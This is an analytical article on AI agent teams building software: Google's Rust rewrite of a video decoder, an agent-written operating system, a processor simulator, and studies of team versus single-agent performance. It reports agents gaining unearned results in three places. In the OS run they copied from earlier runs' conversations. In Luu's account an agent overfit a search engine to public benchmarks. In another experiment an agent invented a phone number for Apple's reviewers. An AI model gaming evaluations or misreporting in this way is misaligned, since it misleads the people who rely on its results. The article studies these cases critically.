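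Bit-exact output can be the wrong requirement for hostile files. If the C++ decoder reads memory outside the video, its picture depends on whatever was in that memory, and the Rust decoder shouldn't reproduce it. It is more sensible to require that the Rust decoder produce a picture or report an error for any file, and never crash or run forever.

Google's security team used a stronger method, differential fuzzing, when it replaced C code in giflib, an image library, with Rust (InfoQ, *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing*, 2026). A differential fuzzer generates huge numbers of odd files, for instance by flipping bytes in valid ones, runs both programs on each file, and saves any file on which their outputs differ. Somebody then has to decide which program is wrong, and InfoQ reports that the project showed AI translations still need human oversight.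 Neither account of the libgav1 work mentions fuzzing. If Google did fuzz the new decoder, the results would be more reassuring than tests on another thousand ordinary clips.

### From 40 seconds to about 8

Suppose a clip has 600 frames and the original decodes it in 10 seconds. "20 to 30% faster" could mean that the final version has higher throughput, decoding 72 to 78 frames per second instead of 60, or that it takes 20 to 30% less time, finishing in 7 to 8 seconds.

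| Version | Time | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original C++ | 10 s | 60 |
| First Rust version | 40 s | 15 |
| Final version, if "faster" means throughput | 7.7 to 8.3 s | 72 to 78 |
| Final version, if "faster" means time saved | 7 to 8 s | 75 to 86 |

On that machine, the first version couldn't play an ordinary 30-frame video without stuttering, even though it decoded every pixel correctly. The final version is about five times as fast.

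It is unclear from the published accounts which meaning Google intended. Leiphone writes that the "running speed" was 20 to 30% higher, which suggests throughput, while Cornelißen describes the Rust version as 20 to 30% "ahead". Throughput is probably the better guess, though the two readings differ by less than a second here.

It would be more useful to know what Google timed, but the accounts of libgav1 don't include the kind of detail published for two other projects. Prossimo's *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* names the video, its resolution, the timing tool and the processor family. After using AI to rewrite a parser in Rust, the developers of ast-grep, a code-search tool, reported a 30% gain for the parser alone and about 22% for the whole program.

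The comparison is also with the old libgav1, not with dav1d, which Kempf describes in *Let dav2d be* as the most widely deployed AV1 software decoder, with users including Chrome, Firefox and VLC. A Rust libgav1 that is 30% faster than the old one could still be slower than dav1d.

### How agents sped up the Rust code

The accounts of the November result don't explain which changes produced it, but Google had described similar work on libgav1 in September, when Kavukcuoglu announced Argon. In the September work, an agent started from an existing Rust version and replaced 32,000 lines of SIMD code. Antipov reports that the agent ran benchmarks repeatedly, studied the compiler's output, and looked for safe Rust that the compiler would turn into SIMD instructions automatically. The new version was 2.7 times faster than the earlier Rust version, produced identical video output, and came close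 to the speed of the optimised C++.

A simple loop shows why the compiler's output is worth studying. This one adds the stored corrections to a row of predicted pixels:

```rust
for i in 0..n {
    out[i] = pred[i] + diff[i];
}
```

Rust may have to check on every pass that `i` is within all three lists. Since any of these checks could stop the program, the compiler may process the pixels one at a time. The programmer can instead cut the lists to the right length before the loop:

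```rust
let out = &mut out[..n];
let pred = &pred[..n];
let diff = &diff[..n];
```

Now the compiler can prove that `i` is always in range, drop the checks inside the loop, and add many pixels at once. The code is still safe. An agent can look for SIMD instructions in the compiler's output, run the benchmark, and try another version if the compiler hasn't used them.

According to the librav1e page, leaving SIMD to the compiler is often insufficient for complex video codecs, so the near-C++ result Antipov reports is impressive. Another option is to write the SIMD operations explicitly in safe Rust. *rav1d-safe 0.5.7* on docs.rs describes a fork of rav1d that does this, replacing 160,000 lines of assembly.

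The September and November figures probably come from different runs. A 2.7-fold speedup would cut the 40-second version's time to 14.8 seconds, which is not close to the original's 10. Hałas also says that people wrote the earlier Rust version, whereas agents wrote the slow version in the November account.

The final result also doesn't show that Rust is faster than C++. Leiphone reports that the Rust version beat both the C++ and hand-written assembly, so the original had already been carefully optimized, but even carefully optimized code can often be made faster. Hancke found that Opus, an audio format, encoded 20% faster in desktop Chromium after he turned on a newer set of SIMD instructions. If libgav1 had missed similar optimizations, agents could have added them in C++ too. A fair test of the languages would give one team the C++ and another the Rust, with the same tools and time.

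### Adding a speed target

The agents' code had to produce identical output to be accepted, and they met this requirement first. A decoder can meet it even if it takes 40 seconds instead of 10. The agents improved the speed only once they also had to meet a target for it.

Other projects fit this pattern. Daily AI News' *Wedeo* describes a Rust version of the video program FFmpeg that Claude wrote under a person's direction. Automatic tests compare its output bit for bit with FFmpeg's after every change. The Rust version is significantly slower than FFmpeg, even though it includes FFmpeg's assembly code. The AV2 decoder's documentation describes its speed as "unoptimized and unmeasured" because correctness was the only goal.

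A target doesn't guarantee success, though. Rav1d's developers wanted a fast decoder from the beginning and reused dav1d's assembly. They started in March 2023 and had basically finished by September 2024. In *$20,000 rav1d AV1 Decoder Performance Bounty*, Aas (2025) reported that rav1d passed all of dav1d's tests but was still about 5% slower, and offered $20,000 for help closing the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in libgav1 came from the target, because the agents received the profiling tools at the same time. The target showed that the decoder was too slow and gave the agents a reason to keep working on it, while the profiler showed which functions to fix. The human experts who worked with the agents may also have contributed ideas at this stage, since someone presumably noticed that the first version was too slow and changed the instructions.

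Comparing pixels would catch an agent that gained speed by skipping one of the smoothing filters, but it can't detect code that is fast only on the benchmark videos. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine against a public set of benchmarks, and the engine became heavily specialised for them. After Luu warned the agent that there was also a hidden benchmark, it made the improvements more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became "ok-ish". For a decoder, the equivalent is to keep some videos away from the agents and check both pixels and speed on those.

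A decoder can be exact and fast but use too much memory and battery power, so both need their own limits, particularly on phones. Whether people can maintain the code is harder to check automatically, so somebody still has to read it.

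## Systems built from scratch: an operating system and a processor simulator

A team that translates a video decoder can compare every pixel with the old program's output, but a program written from scratch has to be checked another way. In May 2026, Google's agents wrote an operating system, and Google played Doom on it to show that it worked. In August, Google reported that a team had written a processor simulator, and gave the difference between the simulator's timing and that of real hardware.

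### An operating system for $917

Google's engineers asked for a working operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free set of levels and artwork for the 1993 game Doom. The agents had to write the kernel, the file system, the code that manages processes and memory, and the drivers for the screen and keyboard. The agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. According to Google, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't complete the task.

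| | Whole run | Average per model call |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 15,314 | |
| Input tokens | over 339 million | about 22,000 |
| All tokens, including cache reads, output and thinking | over 2.6 billion | about 170,000 |
| Cost at API prices | $916.92 | about 6 cents |

The team had 93 subagents, which made about 165 calls each. Most of the 2.6 billion tokens were probably cache reads. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and AI companies charge less for text the model has already processed. This would explain the average price of only 35 cents per million tokens.

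Google didn't give the running time, but MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) puts it at 12 hours, which would mean a new call every 2.8 seconds on average. If each call took ten seconds, only three or four would have been running at a time. MCP Directory also concludes that the agents mostly took turns, which is plausible because a driver is hard to test before there is a kernel to run it.

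Another well-known project, in which Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, cost about $20,000, or 20 times as much (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). But compiling Linux is a far harsher test than running one game, so the difference in price doesn't measure the teams' relative efficiency.

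### What Doom needs from an operating system

Doom tests several parts of an operating system at once, although one reader who had written an operating system questioned its value as a test in a comment on a critique of Google's post. The game loads its levels from files, redraws the screen many times a second and reacts to keys, so a serious fault in any of these is obvious to the player. It is also much older than the agents, so nobody wrote it to suit their system.

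But Doom doesn't need much. It does almost all its arithmetic with whole numbers, so it can run on a system that doesn't support fractions. Google said its system lacked that support, along with several other features:

- floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions
- hardware acceleration, such as using a graphics chip to draw the screen
- complex multi-threading
- sandboxing, which limits the files and memory a program can reach
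- just-in-time compilation, which browsers use to run JavaScript quickly
- complex audio and video decoding

Google fairly described the system as barebones, adding that other components were missing too and that the code was not as good as veteran developers would write. A modern web browser needs nearly everything on the list. Without sandboxing, the system would also be poorly suited to running untrusted programs.

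### The run that finished too quickly

The team finished suspiciously fast the first time it got the whole system to build. Google's engineers found that the agents had looked at conversations left over from earlier runs. The engineers added what they called anti-cheating measures and guardrails, then started a fresh run, which produced the system that Google described.

Google went on to explain only one anti-cheating measure, the Auditor's static analysis. It would not catch the problem the engineers had just found, because code copied from an earlier run can be a complete, working implementation. To prevent that kind of copying, the engineers had to delete the old conversations or block access to them. They presumably did, since Google called the next run fresh, but the post doesn't describe how.

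The run's speed revealed that it had been copied. A smaller leak would be harder to notice. If the agents found one forgotten note about which memory layout had worked last time, they might save an hour out of twelve, and the run would look normal.

### Was it really a single prompt?

Later that week, five researchers, most of them at Princeton University, published a critique. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called the claim of a single prompt misleading. They wrote that Google had admitted halfway through its post that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. They asked how specific the prompt was and how many attempts it had taken to write.

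This misreads Google's post. The phrase comes from a passage about how Google organised its agent teams, and the lines it refers to are the team's standing instructions. Google described the request for the operating system elsewhere, as "a single high-level prompt". The mistake is understandable because Google also called the instructions prompts, and it published neither the instructions nor the request.

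The researchers' underlying question still matters, because people wrote the standing instructions. The parts Google describes are the seven roles, the Orchestrator's handover to a successor, the check for stuck agents and the final audit, none of which is specific to operating systems. But the instructions run to thousands of lines and could contain much more. An instruction to set up the interrupt table before turning interrupts on, for example, would solve a small part of building this operating system, whereas one to test each part before starting the next would help with any program.

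The engineers added at least one part of the setup, the anti-cheating measures, after the copied run in the operating system work. They probably fixed other weaknesses the same way as they watched the agent team fail. This is ordinary engineering, but it means a lot of human work came before the single prompt.

Rabanser and colleagues also suspected that Google might have overfitted the setup to this task, so that it would do worse on other large programs. Google had some evidence against this. It said its agent teams had also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform, all usable but less polished and secure than commercial products. It also released what it called "this exact same agent team orchestration" to subscribers that day, as /teamwork-preview, so anyone willing to pay could try the team on a different program. The release is a better answer to the charge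 of overfitting than Google's list of successes, because Google couldn't choose which tasks its customers would try.

### Human help and failed attempts

Google wrote that the system had "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". Rabanser and colleagues objected that Google never defined this phrase. They asked whether any agent had asked a person for help, whether anyone had restarted the run, approved an action or made a fix by hand, and how many tries the team had needed.

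According to Google's post, the Sentinel restarted stuck agents automatically. The post doesn't mention approvals or restarts of the whole run. Clicking "approve" isn't guidance in the ordinary sense, but a run that needs those approvals would stop without a person to give them.

The more important gap is the number of tries. The copied run drew on conversations from "past runs", and Google called it the first to build the system from start to finish, so earlier attempts must have failed. The $916.92 covers one build, and the next user should expect to pay that amount only if the final setup succeeds every time. If it succeeds once in five tries, the expected cost is about $4,600.

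Kapoor and colleagues, a larger group that includes all five critics, discuss this problem in what they call open-world evaluations. In these, an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times, and people then study in detail what it did. One success shows that the task is possible, but it is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The group recommends reporting a success rate for a given budget where that is affordable.

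Their own experiment illustrates the detail missing from Google's post. They had an agent write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where some login details were stored, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost $1,000, of which only $25 went to writing the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

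The May team may really have worked alone after the first prompt, unlike the teams behind the November results from Google Research. The operating system was a much easier project than translating Zircon, with no existing users or tests to satisfy.

### Where the code came from

Small operating systems are a common university project, and the code for many is public. Google raised this itself and asked whether the result was "real intelligence or just regurgitation". Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that Google never checked. It reported no comparison of the agents' code with public code and no search of the logs for signs of copying.

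To address the question of whether the agents had merely regurgitated existing code for the operating system, Google had the team reproduce AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It considered this task closer to research. The agents wrote the training code, trained a neural network on Google's TPUs for a 9×9 board, and built an app in which a person could play against it. Google concluded that this was not simple regurgitation. But the AlphaZero project doesn't establish where the operating system's code came from, and there are public versions of AlphaZero too. Google also didn't report how well the program played, which it could have measured with a hundred games against an opponent of known strength.

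Anyone comparing the code with public code would have to judge which similarities suggest copying. On a standard PC, a driver for the traditional keyboard interface has to read from port 0x60, so finding that number in two drivers is not evidence of copying. If both contain the same unnecessary line or the same misspelled comment, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

Even a clean result would leave the researchers' other worry, that the model may have learned so many small operating systems in training that writing another is easy for it. The operating system is usable either way, but a project with no public examples to follow would be much better evidence of whether a team could write a kind of program that doesn't exist yet.

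### No code to inspect

The last objection is that Google did not release the prompt, code or logs, only a short video and its own account. This is the most serious objection because releasing them would have settled most of the others. With the code, an outsider could have started the system, tried programs other than Doom and searched for copied passages. The logs would have shown how often a person stepped in. They might have been too long for anyone to read in full, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automatic searches of such logs can miss things, which is one reason they want logs made public.

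Google's August announcement lists new projects without mentioning the operating system, its code or the critique.

The researchers credited Google with publishing the exact cost and token count, which many similar projects don't. They also thought the experiment added to the evidence that agent teams can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck. A reader objected in the comments that this didn't follow, because the critique had just explained that Google hadn't published enough to judge. The reader has a point, since the evidence for the long run also comes only from Google. But the conclusion is modest enough to hold even if the agents had copied half the code, provided they got through 15,314 calls and ended with a system that runs the game.

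### A simulator that predicts timing

On 31 August, Google (2026) reported that a team of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash had written a "cycle-accurate, out-of-order" simulator of a RISC-V processor from scratch. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, and a simulator is a program that imitates the processor on another computer. This one can start xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and reach the shell, where a user types commands.

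A processor works in steps called cycles, which are set by a clock. The simplest simulators only have to produce the right results, but a cycle-accurate one must also predict how many cycles the processor takes. Chip designers use such simulators to estimate how fast a design will be before manufacturing it, so a simulator with wrong timing could lead them to build the slower of two designs.

Timing is hard to predict if the processor works out of order, which means that it starts on later instructions while an earlier one is waiting. An example needs some realistic delays. Chatzopoulos, Fragkoulis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accurate Performance Modeling of RISC-V Designs*, studied an out-of-order RISC-V core that takes 1 cycle to read a number from its cache and 100 cycles if the number isn't there. Suppose a program does the following:

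1. It reads a number that isn't in the cache.
2. It adds 1 to that number.
3. It does 20 other additions that don't use the number.

Suppose also that the processor can start one instruction per cycle, and that each addition takes one cycle.

| How the simulator treats the program | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Every instruction takes one cycle | 22 |
| In order: everything waits for the number | 121 |
| Out of order: the 20 additions run during the wait | 101 |

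All three simulators compute the same results, so xv6 could boot on any of them. Booting it would hardly reveal that the cycle counts were wrong by a factor of five.

Small details also affect the cycle count. An out-of-order processor keeps a list of unfinished instructions so that it can complete them in the program's order, and the core in the 2021 study has room for 64. If the program above had 200 independent additions, the list would fill up during the wait and the processor would pause, so the program would take about 240 cycles. A simulator with a 128-entry list would predict about 200 cycles, even though all of its sums would still be correct.

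### How good is 0.71%?

Google compared the simulator's cycle counts with what it called "hardware ground truth" and found an error of 0.71%.

An older simulator, R2VM, gives some idea of how good this is. *Accelerate Cycle-Level Full-System Simulation of Multi-Core RISC-V Systems with Binary Translation* (2020) reports that R2VM scored 2.09 on the CoreMark benchmark, against 2.10 for the detailed hardware design, a difference of about 0.5%. But R2VM simulated a simple in-order processor, and CoreMark is small enough to fit in the cache, so delays from main memory hardly affected the score. When the developers tested their model of how several cores keep their caches consistent, the error was around 10%.

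The agents' 0.71% is therefore very good if Google measured it on large programs that often wait for memory. If Google used only small programs that fit in the cache, the figure is still good for an out-of-order processor, but less remarkable. The announcement doesn't name the programs.

Google also doesn't identify the hardware, which could be a chip or a detailed design for one, since researchers use both. In *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025), researchers adjusted two open core designs, Rocket and BOOM, to resemble two commercial RISC-V processors, using 40 tiny programs that each test one feature. If Google's reference was an open design like BOOM, the agents may have been able to look up details such as how many unfinished instructions the processor can track. With a commercial chip, they might have had to work these out from measurements. Chatzopoulos and colleagues note that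 open RISC-V designs let developers avoid errors that come from not knowing how the hardware works. Errors from details that developers leave out to keep the simulator fast are harder to avoid. Google didn't give the simulator's speed, so it isn't clear how much detail the agents could include.

An average can also hide large errors. If the simulator predicted 10% too many cycles for one program and 10% too few for another of the same length, the average would be right. A designer who relied on either prediction would still be misled, so the error for each program would be more useful than a single figure.

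Even with these gaps, the 0.71% is stronger evidence than the game of Doom. Google chose what to show in its demonstration, and a viewer can't tell a sound operating system from one that would crash an hour later. The agents didn't control the hardware's cycle counts, so a poor simulator would have produced a worse figure. Other people can also repeat the measurement once they know the programs and the hardware. For the operating system, Google could have reported how many programs from an existing test collection ran correctly, or how long the system ran without crashing.

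The measurement doesn't resolve every objection that Rabanser and colleagues made in May. Google described the teams in its framework as autonomous, but didn't say how many attempts the simulator took or whether people helped. The 0.71% figure also isn't proof that the agents wrote the simulator from scratch, because a team that copied and adjusted gem5, a widely used open-source processor simulator with an out-of-order model, might have reached a similar accuracy.

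## When a team does better than a single agent

The operating system and the processor simulator show that a team of agents can write large programs, but not that the work needed a team. Google didn't report how far one agent would have got with the same model and budget. Antigravity users can run the same models in several cheaper ways, so whenever they start a big job, they have to guess whether it needs a team.

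### Four ways to run a job

| | One agent | Agent with subagents | /boost | /teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | The agent | The main agent, which also defines the subagents | Agents, in an opening phase that sets the goal and strategy | The Orchestrator, with help from Explorers |
| Who checks | The same agent, then the user | The main agent or another subagent, then the user | Agents that alternate between solving and checking | Separate checking agents and falsifiers |
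| How long it runs | Until the job is done or the agent needs the user | 90 seconds in one small example | Presumably much less than a team | Hours or days |
| What it costs | Least | More, because several agents read files and write reports | Requires a paid plan, presumably costs less than a team | About $917 for the May operating system |
| When a person steps in | At the plan, during the work and at the end | The same, if the user wants to | Probably at the start and the end | At the start, at the end, and when the credits run out |

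Antigravity itself is free with tight limits, according to Cornelißen. Subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans get more usage, and companies pay at least $30 per user per month.

Users can get agents working in parallel without a team command. In *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app*, the main agent's plan defined the subagents and their working order. The subagents shared a file that recorded design decisions, and both the server and the front end were running after 90 seconds.

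A long run doesn't require a team either. Antigravity's /goal command keeps the agent working until the job is done, according to Copes. In November Google also added a preview of /swarm, the message-board command, which includes a verifier that checks the agents' work.

### /boost and tightly coupled code

/boost is for problems that are too hard for one pass by an ordinary agent but too small for a team that runs for days. The French article *La plateforme de développement logiciel Google Antigravity* suggests it for hard bugs and for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. According to Google's documentation, the agents in a /boost run first settle the goal and a strategy, then carry it out and verify it in parallel, and finally combine the results.

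Google studied old runs when it worked on /boost. Cornelißen reports that in those runs, successive rounds of writing and revising worked better than dividing the code among parallel agents when the code was tightly coupled, meaning each change affects the next.

That seems to contradict the "parallel" phase in the documentation, but both can be true. Several agents can try different solutions to the whole problem at once, or test one solution in different ways, without dividing the code among themselves. The documentation also predates the November announcement, so Google may have changed the command in between.

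Past runs are weaker evidence than an experiment, because the tasks given to parallel agents may have been harder. Cornelißen also does not quantify the difference. But the finding is plausible, and two small invented tasks illustrate why.

A team can finish sooner than a single agent when the work divides into independent files, as when an accounting program has to import statements from six banks. Every bank uses its own format, but each importer goes in a separate file and returns the same kind of list, with a date, an amount and a description for each payment. If one importer takes ten minutes to write, one agent needs an hour. Six agents need ten minutes, or perhaps fifteen including the time to hand out and collect the work. If one of them makes a mistake, the other five importers still work. The team does little extra work, since each agent only has to read the description of the list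 and its own bank's format.

A program for booking meeting rooms has to start accepting bookings that run past midnight. It has three functions that depend on each other: `load` reads the bookings, `conflicts` looks for overlaps, and `invoice` charges $10 per booking plus $20 per hour. A booking from 23:00 to 01:00 should therefore cost $50.

Suppose three agents take one function each. The agent working on `load` splits the booking at midnight into two one-hour bookings, which is sensible because the rest of the program assumes that a booking falls on a single day. The agent working on `invoice` expects one booking whose end time is earlier than its start time, so it adds 24 hours to the end. In its test, `invoice` charges $50 and passes. When the team puts the functions together, `invoice` receives two bookings, charges the $10 fee twice, and bills the customer $60.

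A single agent that works through the functions in order sees the second fee when it gets to `invoice`. It can mark the two halves as one booking, or go back and make `load` store the time as 23:00 to 25:00. If it changes `load`, `conflicts` also has to look at the next day's bookings, so the agent revises that too. Other agents couldn't have done much of this in advance, because nobody knew what `conflicts` had to handle until the problem in `invoice` turned up.

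A planner could make the parallel version work by deciding at the start how to store a booking that crosses midnight. The three functions would then be almost as independent as the bank importers. But the planner would have to foresee the problem with the fee, and people and agents often discover such problems only when they write the code.

Translations are unusual because the old program has already settled these questions. An agent translating `invoice` from C++ can look up what `load` returns. This is probably part of why Google's largest reported software results are rewrites, and it makes them a poor guide to how a team would do on a new program of the same size.

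Even perfect coordination can't remove the steps that have to happen one after another. If those steps make up half of the work, a thousand agents still need at least half as long as one.

/teamwork may still be useful for tightly coupled code. Its Iterative Coding pattern is meant for such code, and it gives the user successive revisions and separate checking agents in the same run. It is unclear whether the additional agents are worth their cost.

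### How teams lose track of the task

In theory, teams have two advantages over a single agent: a different agent checks the work, and no agent has to fit everything in its context window. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the problems these advantages are supposed to solve, then tested whether teams solved them.

They began with single agents on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of jobs done through a computer's terminal. They collected 193 runs with three models and three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and decides what goes into its context. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted what the agents wrote and did into duties such as planning, acting and verifying.

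Verification made up at most 14% of the agents' output, and most of it came near the end. No run passed without verification, and the pass rate was 36% among the third of runs with the least verification and 74% among the third with the most.

Runs with more verification succeeded twice as often, but how well a run is going may also affect how much verification the agent does. An agent that can't get its program to compile has nothing to test, so it fails and does little verification. Easy tasks may also leave more time for verification. About a quarter of the runs with the most verification still failed.

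The study also measured how much of its history an agent needed at each step. Over a run, the number of earlier steps in the context grew from about 5 to about 30, while the number that were relevant grew only from 1.4 to 3. The share that was relevant fell from 33% to 14%.

These results seem to favour a team like Google's, in which a Reviewer has its own context and checks a change before the job is finished. But Shen and colleagues gave the same 45 tasks to six kinds of team, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the teams had their own problems. The six designs were a sequence of fixed roles, a chain, a star, a group in which every agent could talk to every other, a team with a central orchestrator, and a main agent with subagents.

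- The teams went off track two to five times as often as a single agent. In nearly all of these steps, an agent repeated something that had already been tried.
- Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. The share was highest in the teams that compressed their messages most.
- Newly started agents often lacked background. Their first two steps failed up to 2.3 times as often as their later ones.

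GPT-5.5 also decided which steps were off track. Some repetition is useful in a team. A Reviewer reruns a Worker's tests on purpose, because the Worker might have reported the results wrongly. A team can also waste many steps and still finish the job. But an agent that retries a failed repair because nobody told it about the first attempt wastes money, and the study suggests this is common.

An Antigravity user also complained about lost information in *Has google never heard of the "lossy delegation" problem?* The user argued that subagents waste tokens summarizing files the main agent could have read itself, that the result is worse, and that context windows are now large enough to make this unnecessary. The complaint about summaries is fair, but even with a large context window, the agent still has to find the three relevant steps among thirty.

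Shen and colleagues designed a team that is meant to avoid both problems. It has no central orchestrator and doesn't begin as a team at all:

1. One agent starts on the whole task.
2. If it finds that part of the work should be separate, it proposes subtasks, gives each a goal and acceptance conditions, and lists which ones depend on others.
3. A controller checks the proposal and adds the subtasks to a graph.
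4. Each new agent receives the original instruction, its own goal and conditions, and the results it depends on.
5. The system checks every subtask and finally the complete job, and sends failures back for repair.

In the room-booking example, the first agent could make `invoice` depend on `load`. The agent responsible for `invoice` would then start only after `load` was finished, and it would have the information that `load` splits bookings at midnight.

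With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus, the design outperformed the methods it was compared with on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on a hard part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases. It also used fewer tokens than the other teams on tasks that both solved, but this doesn't show that a team can use fewer tokens than a single agent.

/teamwork shares some features with this design. Its agents pass on a structured record of goals, progress and dependencies, which should reduce repeated work if the record is complete. But its patterns fix the roles and stages when the job begins, and Shen and colleagues, who did not test /teamwork, blame fixed roles for much of the trouble in the teams they did test.

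### Up to 1,024 agents on one program

The Terminal-Bench runs took only about 25 steps each, so one agent could reasonably do the whole job. Much larger programs give a team more work to divide. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research by having up to 1,024 agents rebuild existing software from scratch.

Agensh has no orchestrator. All the agents get the same instructions, and each one repeatedly looks at the state of the project, claims a piece of work, does it, checks it and merges it into the shared code. Each agent announces its claims, discoveries and failed approaches to all the others. An agent that sees another working on the same function can contact it and take a different piece of work.

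The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which agents have to reproduce a program's behaviour within six hours and without internet access. Zhan and colleagues picked the five hardest of its 200 tasks. These five include the video program FFmpeg, the PHP programming language and the document converter pandoc. Every run used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, and the same harness for the individual agents.

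| Agents | Average share of tests passed | Maximum agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 6 |
| 8 | 20.7% | 48 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 192 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 768 |

On these large programs, a team of 128 Agensh agents passed about 50% more tests than a single agent, but eight agents did hardly better than one. So a small team won't necessarily help, although /teamwork's separate checking roles might make better use of eight agents than Agensh did.

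The experiment with 1,024 agents used only pandoc. One agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9%, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. Making the team eight times larger, from 128 to 1,024 agents, added about four percentage points, and the largest team still failed almost half the tests.

Pandoc also seems to suit teams unusually well. With 128 agents, its score rose by 17 points, while scores on the other four tasks rose by less than 8 on average. This may be because pandoc supports many document formats and agents can work on them separately, as with the six bank importers. A thousand agents might have raised the score less on FFmpeg.

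All the runs had the same six-hour limit, but if every agent worked for all six hours, the team of 128 had 128 times as much total working time as the single agent. One agent would need 32 days to match that. The experiment didn't test whether a single agent running that long would have beaten the team, got stuck after a week, or kept improving slowly.

The time each team took to pass 30% of pandoc's tests gives a rough idea of the trade-off for speed. Zhan and colleagues measured progress at intervals, so the teams' times are upper limits.

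| Agents | Time to pass 30% of the tests | Agent-hours by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 2 and 6 hours | 2 to 6 |
| 8 | 1.5 hours | 12 |
| 32 | 1 hour | 32 |
| 128 | 0.5 hours | 64 |

The largest of these teams was at least four times as fast as one agent, but it used more than ten times as many agent-hours. Agent-hours only roughly track cost, since an agent waiting for a compiler uses no tokens. Even so, a user with no deadline would probably choose the single agent to reach 30%. A user who needed the result within the hour would have to use a team, and for that user it is right to compare the two under an equal time limit.

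More agents can also mean more chances to catch a mistake. In the PHP run with 32 agents, several agents approved a change before another found a counterexample. The team withdrew its approval, the agent that had written the change fixed it, and the others reviewed it again. This is only one incident, but it supports Google's decision to have Challengers look for counterexamples instead of relying on agreement among several Reviewers.

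### No comparison at equal cost

Google doesn't appear to have published a test of /teamwork against a single agent with the same model, task and budget. For the operating system, Google compared only two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The August announcement listed the teams' achievements but included no single-agent results. For the November software projects, Cornelißen reports that Google gave no costs in tokens or money, so outsiders can't work out what an equal budget for a single agent would have been.

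The missing test matters because a single agent can also spend a large budget, if only by trying again. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of attempts, and each attempt costs $200. Four independent attempts cost $800 and have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of producing at least one working program. A team that costs $800 is the better purchase only if it succeeds more than 76% of the time.

This calculation depends on having a good falsifier. If a test suite can pick out the working program, the user can throw the other three away. Without such a test suite, the user has to read all four, and a team that delivers one well-checked program may be worth the extra money. Repeated attempts also help less if they all fail for the same reason, such as the job being too large for one agent's context window. Zircon is probably such a job, and it's hard to imagine one ordinary agent finishing it in two weeks.

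The case for a team is less obvious for libgav1, whose translation was about 170,000 lines, only about a fifth as long as Zircon's. Comparing a team with a single agent would also cost less there than on a whole kernel. Google could give one agent, an agent using /boost and a full team the same number of tokens, run each several times, and report how often each produced exact output and how fast its decoder ran.

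### What users paid and what they got

In May, Google advised subscribers on its $200 plan to buy extra credits in advance, because a team would use up their weekly quota "within a couple of tasks", if not during the first. It added that using any model other than Gemini 3.5 Flash would lead to "a particularly hefty bill".

When Google opened the command to all paid plans on 4 June, Mohan wrote that users had been building projects with teams of more than 100 subagents, and he repeated the warning about tokens. Large jobs may still be impractical on the cheaper plans. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, the $200 plan had 20 times the Pro plan's usage limits, and a new $100 plan had five times. If weekly quotas follow the same proportions, a job that uses one week's quota on the $200 plan would use four weeks' quota on the $100 plan and 20 weeks' quota on Pro.

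Some subscribers couldn't start a team. In */teamwork-preview command not working*, a thread on Google's forum, several users reported that Antigravity failed to find a model for the subagents. One had tried two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.6. Another said the command had worked three days earlier. Google replied that the feature was still a preview and asked them to send their logs.

The user who objected to the dozens of Markdown files made the most informative complaint, because they gave the same job to a team and to ordinary Antigravity. The job was a complex refactoring of software that runs language models across a computer's processor and graphics chip. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, the user wrote that the team ran too many tests, kept second-guessing itself and made no meaningful progress. Ordinary Antigravity then completed the work from the same instructions.

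This is one person's account of one run of each, and the second run may have benefited from notes left in the folder during the first. Ordinary Antigravity also used subagents, so the comparison was between a heavy team and a light one. But the result is what we would expect from Google's finding about coupled code. In a program that passes data back and forth between two kinds of chip, a change on one side often forces a change on the other, and a team has to stop and coordinate each time.

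Since then Google has added patterns for different kinds of work and moved to the stronger Gemini 4 models. Users with a hard bug can also try /boost before they pay for a whole team. These changes address the user's complaint that the team was a poor fit for the job, but the agents still keep their records in workspace files, and nobody has published a repeat of the failed refactoring on the new version.

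Anthropic, which offers agent teams in its own programming tool, tells users to check first whether a lighter option is enough, and recommends teams mainly where parallel exploration adds real value. This advice also makes sense for Antigravity. A user can give one module to a single agent, see how much of the quota it uses and whether the tests catch its mistakes, and start a team only if the remaining modules can be changed separately.
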